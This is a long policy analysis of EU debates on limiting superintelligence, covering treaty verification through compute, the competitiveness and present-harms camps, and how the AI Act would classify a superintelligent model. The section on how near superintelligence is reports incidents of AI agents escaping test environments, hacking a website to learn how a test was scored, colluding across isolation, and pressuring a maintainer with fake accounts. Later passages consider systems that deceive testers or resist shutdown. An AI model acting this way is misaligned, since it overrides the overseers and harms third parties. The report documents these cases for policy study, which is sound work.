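The resolution cannot bind the Commission or any national government. It received 405 votes, more than the 361 Parliament would need to formally ask the Commission for a law. But a member who votes for a global agreement might well vote against a European ban, especially if they think only a global rule would be fair to European companies.

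The non-proliferation model also differs from a ban, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant mainly to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Five countries kept their weapons and promised to pursue disarmament. The other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and in return they got access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

An AI agreement on the same lines could let a few countries build the most powerful systems and bar all others from doing so. That might reduce the danger from terrorists or reckless governments. It would do little about loss of control, because a system that escapes its developers is dangerous whoever they are. It would also bar most or all EU countries from building such systems. People who fear superintelligence itself need an agreement that binds the leading countries first.

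Under the EU's usual treaty procedure, the Council would authorise talks on such an agreement, the Commission would normally conduct them, and Parliament would have to consent to the result. Because member states are responsible for their own national security, a treaty covering military AI would probably need their separate signatures as well.

### The Dublin summit and the Commission's advisers

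In Dublin on 13 November, the day after the vote, EU leaders discussed how Europe could build up its AI industry and still develop the technology responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026). Their guests were Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The choice of guests suggests that leaders wanted to hear both concerns before choosing between them. Such meetings of national leaders set the EU's political direction but do not pass laws.

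Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which governments created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That body monitors risks to the global financial system and agrees on standards for banks. The United States, China and the European Commission all belong to it, but its decisions have no legal force. If Canada copies this design, the new board could bring the right countries together fairly quickly and agree on common tests, but it would have no power to stop anyone from training a model.

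Three days after the summit, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which both advise the Commission, published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. In the summary, they recommend "a nuanced approach to the pace of development and deployment", under which lower-risk applications may advance faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards.

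Those recommendations set conditions but do not include a ban, a pause or a ceiling on capability. The advisers do want safety and security to remain "absolute prerequisites for AI development and deployment". Taken literally, this would forbid a company even to develop a system that nobody knew how to make safe, which is close to what supporters of a ban want. But the advisers connect the phrase to enforcing the AI Act and other existing laws, so they probably did not mean it as a new prohibition.

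They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without depending on the companies or countries that develop it. An international agreement would need this too, because a government that cannot assess a frontier model itself has to trust another country's claim that the model is below an agreed limit.

### What inspectors could verify

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, compare the number with sales records and measure the building's electricity use. Satellites can find large sites that a country has not declared.

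Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 290,000 days on one chip, or 30 days on almost 10,000 chips. With their servers and cooling, those chips would draw more than 10 megawatts. A site of that size would be difficult to hide from a determined inspector.

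But the limit would weaken as researchers found more efficient methods. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after three years a laboratory could get the same result with fewer than 400 chips, which would fit in an ordinary server room. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more businesses and universities under it.

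Inspectors also cannot learn what chips are being used for by counting them. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI agents doing research. Uranium is easier to inspect. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bombs generally need about 90%, so inspectors can take a sample and measure its enrichment. Nobody has a comparable measurement that distinguishes a safe AI system from one on the way to superintelligence.

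AI models are also harder to monitor than nuclear material because they can be copied. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, and inspectors can weigh it, seal it and check later that it is still there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. A thief could copy it and leave the original in place, so a returning inspector would find nothing missing.

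In this respect AI is more like biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors, partly because the same laboratories can make vaccines and weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years.

It may be possible to close some of these gaps. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware verification, which would let chips produce evidence of what they have been used for without revealing a company's secrets. He said it could make a future agreement between the United States and China possible, so inspectors cannot use it yet. Amodei's embedded evaluators could see things that counting chips would not reveal, such as a model directing the training of its successor. That works in a company that wants to cooperate, but it is much harder to imagine China letting foreign evaluators into its leading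 laboratories, or the Pentagon letting them into a secret project.

Another weakness of the IAEA as a model is that it inspects mostly countries that have given up nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most to hide and are best able to refuse inspection. Lagodinsky's comparison with arms control is better on this point. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, while still enemies, to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. It helped that missiles are large and that both sides already had many of them.

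A treaty limiting the largest training runs looks verifiable for a few years, if both countries wanted one. A treaty against recursive self-improvement would depend much more on trust, because the work happens mostly in software and on computers that have other uses.

### American resistance

The US government does not want a treaty of either kind. Trump has called superintelligence a race to win, and his technology adviser has rejected global governance of AI. Other US officials argue that slowing down could give China an advantage.

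The White House prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September, eight days after the leaders' call, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Geese and Agius Saliba oppose this kind of self-regulation.

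American policy is less hostile to cooperation than that suggests. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. He also praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not limit AI development, but it would put the two countries that matter most in direct contact. Because it is bilateral, Europeans who want to take part cannot assume that the United States and China need them.

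Both governments would also face a contradiction in Amodei's plan. He wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese leaders could see an agreement on those terms as making their disadvantage permanent. Without the controls, however, the United States would lose much of its ability to slow China down if an agreement failed.

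The US president negotiates treaties, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Even a willing president would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 took part. The Future of Life Institute greeted the Senate results of November 2026 with a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning", and some Europeans may hope that Washington will change course after that month's congressional elections.

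A new Congress could do more by passing a law along the lines Amodei suggested, which would directly bind most of the leading companies. The president could veto it, and overriding him would again take two-thirds, this time in both chambers. A domestic law is still the more realistic hope for Europeans, because American voters and companies have their own reasons to ask for one.

Until then, the EU, the UK, Canada and the others that signed the September call could share incident reports, recognise each other's test results and refuse to admit any model that had not passed an agreed test. Losing a dozen markets would hurt a company more than losing one, so together they would have more influence over what companies sell than the EU has alone. They would have much less influence over a system that a company built in California and kept for itself.

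## The views against new limits aimed at superintelligence

Many Europeans do not want new limits aimed at superintelligence, and they fall into two camps. The first is strongest on the centre-right, in national governments and in industry. It thinks Europe already regulates too much and does not build enough, and it generally wants fewer rules for AI companies. The second consists largely of digital rights groups and academics, who think superintelligence is speculation and that talk of it helps the companies lawmakers should be restraining. Many of them want more rules for AI companies.

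### The competitiveness case

The day after von der Leyen endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) described a mixed response from members of the European Parliament. Sceptics noted that most of the world's leading AI developers are based outside Europe, and doubted that Europe could shape a technology it does not make.

The figures support opponents' claim that Europe is far behind. According to 凤凰网's *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026), a Chinese report on the work of the EU's industrial AI envoy, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers released 35, and European developers, including those in the United Kingdom, released two. That count must credit most of Google DeepMind's models to its American parent, although the laboratory is based in London, so it shows who owns frontier AI better than where it is built.

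Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, made a more careful version of the argument to Soares and Jahangir. She said Europe does not need to win the race to build the largest models, but warned that expertise at the frontier builds on itself, including the ability to evaluate AI systems. A regulator with no experience of building such models may not know what to ask a company that builds them. This is a good reason to train and hire experts but a weaker reason to reject limits, because the EU already collects information from OpenAI and Anthropic without a comparable laboratory.

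Some members of Parliament have responded to dangerous models by calling for Europe to build its own. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* covers a debate about models with strong hacking abilities, such as Claude Mythos. Beata Szydło, a Polish conservative, regretted that the EU was "losing out" in the AI race. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, thought Europe had "a few months at most" to build its own systems. Jaroslava Pokorná Jermanová, a Czech member of the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, preferred to spend the money on protecting infrastructure and testing cybersecurity.

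Employers add that rules burden lagging companies most. The German and French employers' federations, BDI and MEDEF, warned of "regulatory overclocking" and asked for simple rules in *Artificial Intelligence as a driver of transformation in the EU* (2025). Compliance has fixed costs. If testing a model and writing the reports costs €5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns €10 billion, but 5% for one that earns €100 million.

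This argument is stronger against the Act's high-risk rules, which affect thousands of ordinary businesses, than against limits on the most powerful models. Few European companies train models large enough for the systemic-risk duties to apply. Mistral AI is the main exception. Outside researchers estimate that it trained its Large 2 model in 2024 with about twice the threshold of 10^25 operations. Even so, under the Code of Practice, companies behind the frontier do not need outside evaluators for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed.

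A worldwide limit on AI capability would constrain the leading developers first and might help European developers catch up. If only the EU adopted the limit, European developers would have to stop at a level their rivals could pass. Concern about competitiveness is therefore a strong argument against an EU-only limit but a much weaker one against a global treaty.

### The envoy's warning

Von der Leyen often sounds like an opponent of new limits. In August 2026, about three weeks before she endorsed slowing down, she told French employers that AI was "an economic and technological battle", according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). She also said that European businesses were adopting AI about as fast as their American competitors.

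Her special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, was less reassuring. In a blueprint he gave her on 30 November, he estimated that Europe had about 12 to 18 months to build momentum if it wanted to be among the leaders in industrial AI. He called Europe "far behind" the United States and China in developing AI but thought it could still gain a great deal from using it, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), a Danish newspaper report. He had planned a full report for March 2027, but AI was moving too fast to wait until then.

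Snabe proposes that Europe compete in six sectors: health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. He reasons that AI for factories and hospitals needs engineering knowledge and good industrial data, which Europe has. "Winning in AI isn't just about technology," he said (quoted in Vyggo, 2026, *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI*). However, China has the same strengths. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59% of the world total, according to 凤凰网.

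He also wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to rise from under 5% to 15% by 2030. Europe would have to more than triple its capacity, because the world total is growing too. If world capacity doubled every year for four years, Europe would need about 48 times as much as it has now. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) reports that, as part of this effort, the EU invited bids in July to build up to seven very large computing centres, called gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public funds. The EU hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors.

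Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported that he called for simpler rules and faster certification. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists certification of AI models among his four conditions for faster progress, along with data sharing and targeted financing. Certification is a kind of regulation, and one of his principles is that AI must preserve human agency. His plan for economic growth is compatible with strict limits on superintelligence. If Europe earned its money from factory robots and medical software, it would lose less from such limits than the United States would.

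But much industrial software may run on general-purpose models. A hospital tool built on an American frontier model improves when the model does, so a limit on the model would hold back the tool. Snabe also wants Europe to develop its own language and industrial models, and lists "globally competitive capabilities" in AI models among his goals for 2030.

His recommendations are not binding. The Commission is still reviewing them, and the public can comment until 22 January 2027. Critics question his independence because he chairs Siemens, which sells industrial AI. In June, 41 centre-left members of Parliament raised a possible conflict of interest, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). In The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), civil society groups wrote that the conflict "cannot be mitigated". Siemens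 could profit from a policy that favours industrial AI, so outsiders should check his estimate of 12 to 18 months before legislators rely on it.

### How the AI Omnibus put part of this view into law

The competitiveness camp has already won one important change. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral's Arthur Mensch, asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Mistral still signed the Code of Practice, so its request for more time was not a refusal to follow the rules.

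In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also called the EU's AI rules confusing and asked for a pause. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had become a guide for the Commission, said the stage covering high-risk systems should wait until Europe better understood its drawbacks. He did not make the same complaint about the rules for general-purpose models.

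The Commission at first appeared to refuse to pause the AI Act. On 22 September its official Yvo Volman told a parliamentary committee, "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act", quoted in Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). On 18 November, at a summit in Berlin, France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the Omnibus the next day. The proposal delayed only some of the rules, so Volman's statement was technically still true.

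The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once technical standards were ready, with final deadlines that would apply even if they were not. Parliament and the Council made those deadlines the fixed start dates, which gave companies more certainty. The duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment were delayed by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. The Omnibus also widened exemptions for smaller companies.

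Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who led work on the package with Michael McNamara, told Parliament, "We have over-regulated Europe," according to Brussels Signal. Support for the package fell from 569 votes in March to 423 in June. Abstentions rose from 23 to 174 while opposition barely grew, which means many members withheld their support without voting against it. Members who disliked the delay also had a reason not to oppose the package, because it included the ban on nudifier apps.

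None of this loosened or postponed the duties on models with systemic risk. Business leaders had asked for a two-year delay to the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got a shorter delay for high-risk systems and none for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus is therefore good evidence that the EU will ease rules for European industry when enough governments ask, but little evidence of whether it would accept a limit on superintelligence. In 2023, three governments wanted only voluntary codes for foundation models. They have not persuaded the EU to abandon binding duties, and one of them, Germany, has since signed the call for human control of frontier models.

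### The present-harms case

Members of the second camp say that AI already harms people, and that lawmakers who worry about superintelligence are neglecting those people. A group of scientists listed discrimination, privacy violations, and psychological and environmental harm in *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, a press release about their 2025 letter to von der Leyen. These harms have identifiable victims, such as a job applicant whom a biased program rejects.

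The computer scientists Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, describe the drawbacks of planning for speculative systems. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024 and 48% of the Dublin area's in 2023. Shrishak and Birhane also object to the Commission's "AI first" policy, which encourages organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions.

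They argue that expectations of superintelligence have entered official plans. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission wrote that the next frontier models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". A government that expects this leap has a reason to buy more computers and subsidise more data centres, and much of the money may go to the companies whose executives predicted it. The Commission paid nearly €200 million to Amazon Web Services and Microsoft for cloud computing between 2020 and 2024.

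These companies can benefit from fear of AI as well as from hope about it. A company that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that the product is powerful. It can present itself as the responsible developer and help write rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked von der Leyen's speech partly because the language came from Anthropic's chief executive. She also complained that Europeans know they need their own infrastructure but "behave as if we have to advance through Big Tech". Much of the competitiveness camp would agree with her about the infrastructure.

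She and others in this camp are not defending AI companies' freedom to build what they like. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks business lobbying in Brussels, told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook", referring to lobbying over the Omnibus. The Omnibus delayed rules meant to protect people from unfair decisions about jobs, loans and benefits, so the competitiveness camp won at the expense of the people this camp wants to protect.

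Business lobbying explains that delay much better than distraction by fears of superintelligence does. The delay's supporters talked about missing standards and the burden on business, and they left the rules for frontier models in place. In the same law, they banned nudifier apps, which are already causing harm.

There is also some experimental evidence against the idea that one worry drives out the other. In a 2025 paper, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi described experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. People who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about them, but remained just as worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators, however, have limited time, and a committee that works on one subject for a month cannot use that month for another. The argument is therefore more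 convincing when applied to officials' time than to public opinion.

The argument about companies' interests gives a reason to check what executives say, but it does not show that they are wrong. Some of the best-known people calling for a ban, such as Stuart Russell, are academics. Mark Zuckerberg, who has as much to gain from AI as his competitors, opposed a general slowdown.

### The scientists' letter and the Commission's answer

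The present-harms camp made its most prominent protest after von der Leyen's speech about the EU's budget on 20 May 2025. She said that when governments negotiated the current budget, people expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* also quotes her conclusion that the next budget would have to respond quickly to change, which was an argument for flexible spending rather than for a law on AI.

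The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), where Shrishak works, used the EU's rules on access to documents to find the claim's source. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission's sources were statements by Amodei, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three run companies that gain when governments expect rapid progress.

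On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking her to withdraw the claim. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted 73 signatories from Europe, the United Kingdom and North America, and Shrishak and Birhane reported more than 200 a week later. The signatories called the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (text reproduced in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They also asked her to seek impartial scientific evidence in future.

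A Commission spokesperson answered that the Commission meant AI was advancing faster than earlier forecasts had implied, and that it was not predicting human-level AI in the following year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson added that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios.

That claim is more defensible than von der Leyen's "we expect this to happen already next year", and hard to reconcile with it. The Commission had in effect dropped the prediction without withdrawing it. It also named no scientific source for the prediction, so the signatories were right about the evidence.

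The signatories were less careful about what von der Leyen had said. She spoke of AI approaching human reasoning, but they criticised claims about "superintelligence" and "AGI", words she had not used in that sentence. They also contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof". Nobody can formally prove when a future technology will arrive, so every forecast would fail that test, including one that superintelligence is far away.

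The dispute over how the Commission handles evidence continued. The ICCL later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies. According to RTÉ, the ICCL alleged that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in a Commission reply to a request for documents. This supports the ICCL's view that officials should check what they get from AI companies, though it has no bearing on when superintelligence might arrive.

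### How near is superintelligence?

The Commission was right that forecasts had shortened. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, AI researchers collectively gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. They gave a 10% chance of this by 2027. Von der Leyen's "next year" was therefore much earlier than most experts expected, although she was describing a lower bar than superiority at every task.

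Such forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, almost 70 years later than for every *task*. The two questions are nearly the same, since a job is made up of tasks. Legislators should therefore not base a law on either date.

Two developments weaken the sceptics' case. In July 2025, four months before the letter, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems are new every year and need long chains of reasoning. By late 2026 the best models could do some research mathematics and programming better than most specialists, so in those subjects the prediction that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 was not hype.

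The other event was a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their operators' control. Von der Leyen mentioned agents that had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In August, the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

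In another test that month, the UK's AI Security Institute turned off the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran the project. The institute found no resulting harm.

These incidents partly address the scientists' complaint about sources. In 2025 the Commission relied on three executives, but a year later it could cite outside investigators, who had less reason to exaggerate. Still, the incidents are better evidence that people can lose control of capable agents than that superintelligence is near. For example, the seven hundred agents that attacked a website to find out how a test was marked were dangerous without being more intelligent than people.

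Break-ins by AI agents make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. An agent that breaks into a company's computers has already done damage, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence. Someone who wants lawmakers to concentrate on present harms now has a reason to support strict rules for frontier models as well.

The evidence on self-improvement, which could bring superintelligence sooner, is mixed. Amodei said in September that it was already speeding up progress. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its own progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains. These are companies'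 accounts of their own work, so the scientists' warning about interested sources applies.

Someone could accept that AI has advanced much faster than most experts expected and still doubt that it will soon surpass people at nearly everything. Whether the EU should legislate now depends on how long a law takes as well as on when superintelligence is likely to arrive. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption. Legislators can wait for better evidence if superintelligence is 20 years away, but if there is even a 10% chance that it arrives within three years, a law drafted from scratch at that pace could come too late.

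## Would the Act's categories include a superintelligent system?

Suppose a company sells a superintelligent system in the EU that anyone can use online. It writes software, designs drugs and negotiates contracts better than any specialist. The model behind it would almost certainly belong to the Act's top class of general-purpose models, because that class has no upper limit. Whether the system was also high-risk, or illegal, would depend on how people used it.

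### Banned uses

Article 5 would prohibit the system only if somebody sold or used it for one of the banned practices, such as scoring citizens. The ban on manipulation comes closest to the fears about superintelligence. It covers techniques that are meant to distort people's decisions or that have that effect, and legislators explained in Recital 29 that the harm need not be intended. If a system learned to deceive its users and talked them into ruinous decisions, its provider could therefore be breaking the law without having planned the deception or the harm.

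A court would still need evidence of manipulation or deception, and of significant harm that had happened or was reasonably likely. A system that deceived only the engineers testing it might not meet these conditions.

### Human oversight of high-risk uses

The law firm Arthur Cox, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, calls intended purpose a "decisive classification indicator". Annex III does not list AI research or running a company, so a superintelligent system sold only for those purposes would not be high-risk under that annex. If the provider advertised the system for marking exams, it would become high-risk before any school used it.

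A customer can also bring a system into the high-risk category by changing its use. Under Article 25, an employer that turned the general-purpose system into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on the provider's duties, even though it had not built the system and could hardly understand it. Dividing the work among several AI agents would not avoid this classification, since Arthur Cox reports that the Commission would assess such a system as a whole.

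The most demanding of those duties for a superintelligent system would be human oversight, in Article 14. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of the human tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
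- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

A doctor can check an AI's reading of an X-ray because she can read the X-ray too. If a superintelligent system recommended a treatment for reasons no doctor could follow, she could still refuse it, but she would have no good way of knowing when she should. The stop button requirement bears directly on the problem of control, because a system that resisted being switched off would fail it.

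Read strictly, Article 14 would keep a system that nobody can oversee out of every listed use, but companies may not read it that way. For most Annex III uses, providers check their own compliance, and a provider could argue that a recruiter who is free to reject the system's ranking is overseeing it. A provider could also avoid the duty by not offering the system for any listed use. It would lose some customers in hospitals and schools but could keep selling to everyone else.

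### A class with no upper limit

The rules for general-purpose models fit superintelligence much better. A model that outperformed people at nearly everything would easily meet definition 63 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which requires "significant generality".

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models might not cover a superintelligent system with narrow abilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained only to play chess or video games, which is not general-purpose however much computation the developer used. A model with superhuman skill at designing viruses and no other ability might be excluded for the same reason, although it could be more dangerous than many general-purpose models.

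A generally superintelligent model would also belong to the top class, because it would exceed the most advanced models, which are the standard of comparison in definition 64. Since there is no higher class, its developer would have the same four duties as the developer of a model that barely keeps up with the leaders, despite having far more risk to deal with.

The definition measures models against each other. Once a superintelligent model was on sale, today's leading models would no longer come close to matching the best, and their developers could argue that these models had dropped out of the class, even though they were as good at hacking as before. The Commission could reply that the definition refers to the most advanced *models*, in the plural, which leaves room for more than one level. It would be safer for the law to set a fixed minimum level of capability, so that a dangerous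 model stayed in the class however far ahead its successors were.

The definition of systemic risk (65) covers only risks that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to their customers. That wording fits a flaw that thousands of products inherit from one model better than it fits a single system that escapes and acts on its own. A company's lawyers could argue that the definition excludes such a system, but they would probably lose, because legislators listed problems of control among the examples in Recital 110.

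A developer may argue that its model does not belong in the class, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It can submit evidence that its model is less capable than the most capable models. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of fulfilling the duties, not as grounds for exemption. A company certain it had made its superintelligence safe would therefore have to keep assessing the risks.

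### How the compute threshold works

The Commission will usually learn that a model belongs to the class because its developer has counted the computation used in training and found that it passes 10^25 operations. For many language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and then calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 4.2 trillion tokens, because 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^12) is roughly 10^25. A model with half as many parameters would reach it after twice as many tokens.

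The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would reach the threshold only after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Total parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model exceeds the threshold.

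Developers must count the computation used after the first large training run, such as for fine-tuning, and the computation used to generate private training data, including data they throw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation used for all 100.

Some computation does not count toward the threshold, and the exception for distillation could matter for superintelligence. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". The European Commission does not require the developer to count the computation used to train the parent. Suppose a company trains a parent with 5 × 10^26 operations, never sells it, and then uses 4 × 10^24 to train a student that is nearly as capable. The student would be below the threshold, so the presumption would not apply to it.

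Another exception might turn out narrower than the Commission intended. Developers need not count computation used in experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which exempts ordinary research. But if AI agents run the experiments, learn the lessons and change the training method, the exception no longer seems to apply, and the general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. A laboratory with fully automated research might have to count most of the computation its data centres performed that year.

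Developers must estimate the total before the large training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. Their estimates may be wrong by up to 30%, so a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### Why the threshold is ageing

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25, the Act's threshold, after about 15 months and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

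In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Leading companies rarely disclose such figures, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. He thinks better algorithms have contributed more than extra computation to the recent growth in capabilities, though he still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

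In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that the figures were very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation. But "most" allows for exceptions, and a reader replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that relying only on the threshold in California's frontier AI law, 10^26 FLOPs of training compute, could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended the EU's threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, so the training compute for several of them was probably between the two thresholds.

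In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and national governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold is the obvious way to reduce the number of models in the class, but at 10^26 the presumption would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

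A company at the frontier normally uses efficiency gains to build a better model rather than a cheaper one, so training the first superintelligent model would probably take far more than 10^25 operations, and the presumption would apply. Later models are a bigger problem, because a smaller company that repeated the achievement two or three years afterwards might need only a small fraction of the computation, which would not make its model any less dangerous.

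### What happens below the threshold

A superintelligent model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, below the Act's compute threshold, would still legally belong to the top class, since Article 51 refers to capabilities and the threshold only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. Its developer would have the full duties as soon as the model matched the capabilities of the most advanced models. But the European Commission explains that, until it adopts further criteria, only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify, so the developer would not have to tell the Commission that it had such a model.

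The Commission can close this gap for a particular model by designating it, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, which it appointed in June 2026. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider. The list on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* page begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used. The remaining criteria are more useful for recognising superintelligence, and include how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use.

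The annex also covers a model's reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A superintelligent model on general sale would probably pass that number quickly. A developer can ask for a new assessment six months after designation, but must give new reasons.

A company might build a superintelligent system from thousands of cooperating copies of a model that is not itself superintelligent. The Act's top class applies to models rather than systems, but the Commission could also use the criteria on autonomy, tools and scalability to designate the underlying model because of what people can build with it.

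Designation works only if officials know enough about a model to suspect that it qualifies. If the model is on sale, they can test it as any other customer could. The panel met on 23 November and discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations and loss of control, but the European Commission reported no qualified alert from that meeting.

### Plans to change the test

Legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. *Recital 111* states that it "should be adjusted over time" and supplemented with benchmarks. Article 51 requires the European Commission to make such changes when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time.

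Work on measuring capability directly has moved slowly. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, set up a pool of experts to advise on classifying models. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission called computation "an imperfect proxy" for capability and promised to keep looking for other criteria that are easy to use. It may later consider benchmarks when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. But it thought it unfeasible to list precisely which capabilities make a model general-purpose, and defining superintelligence would be harder.

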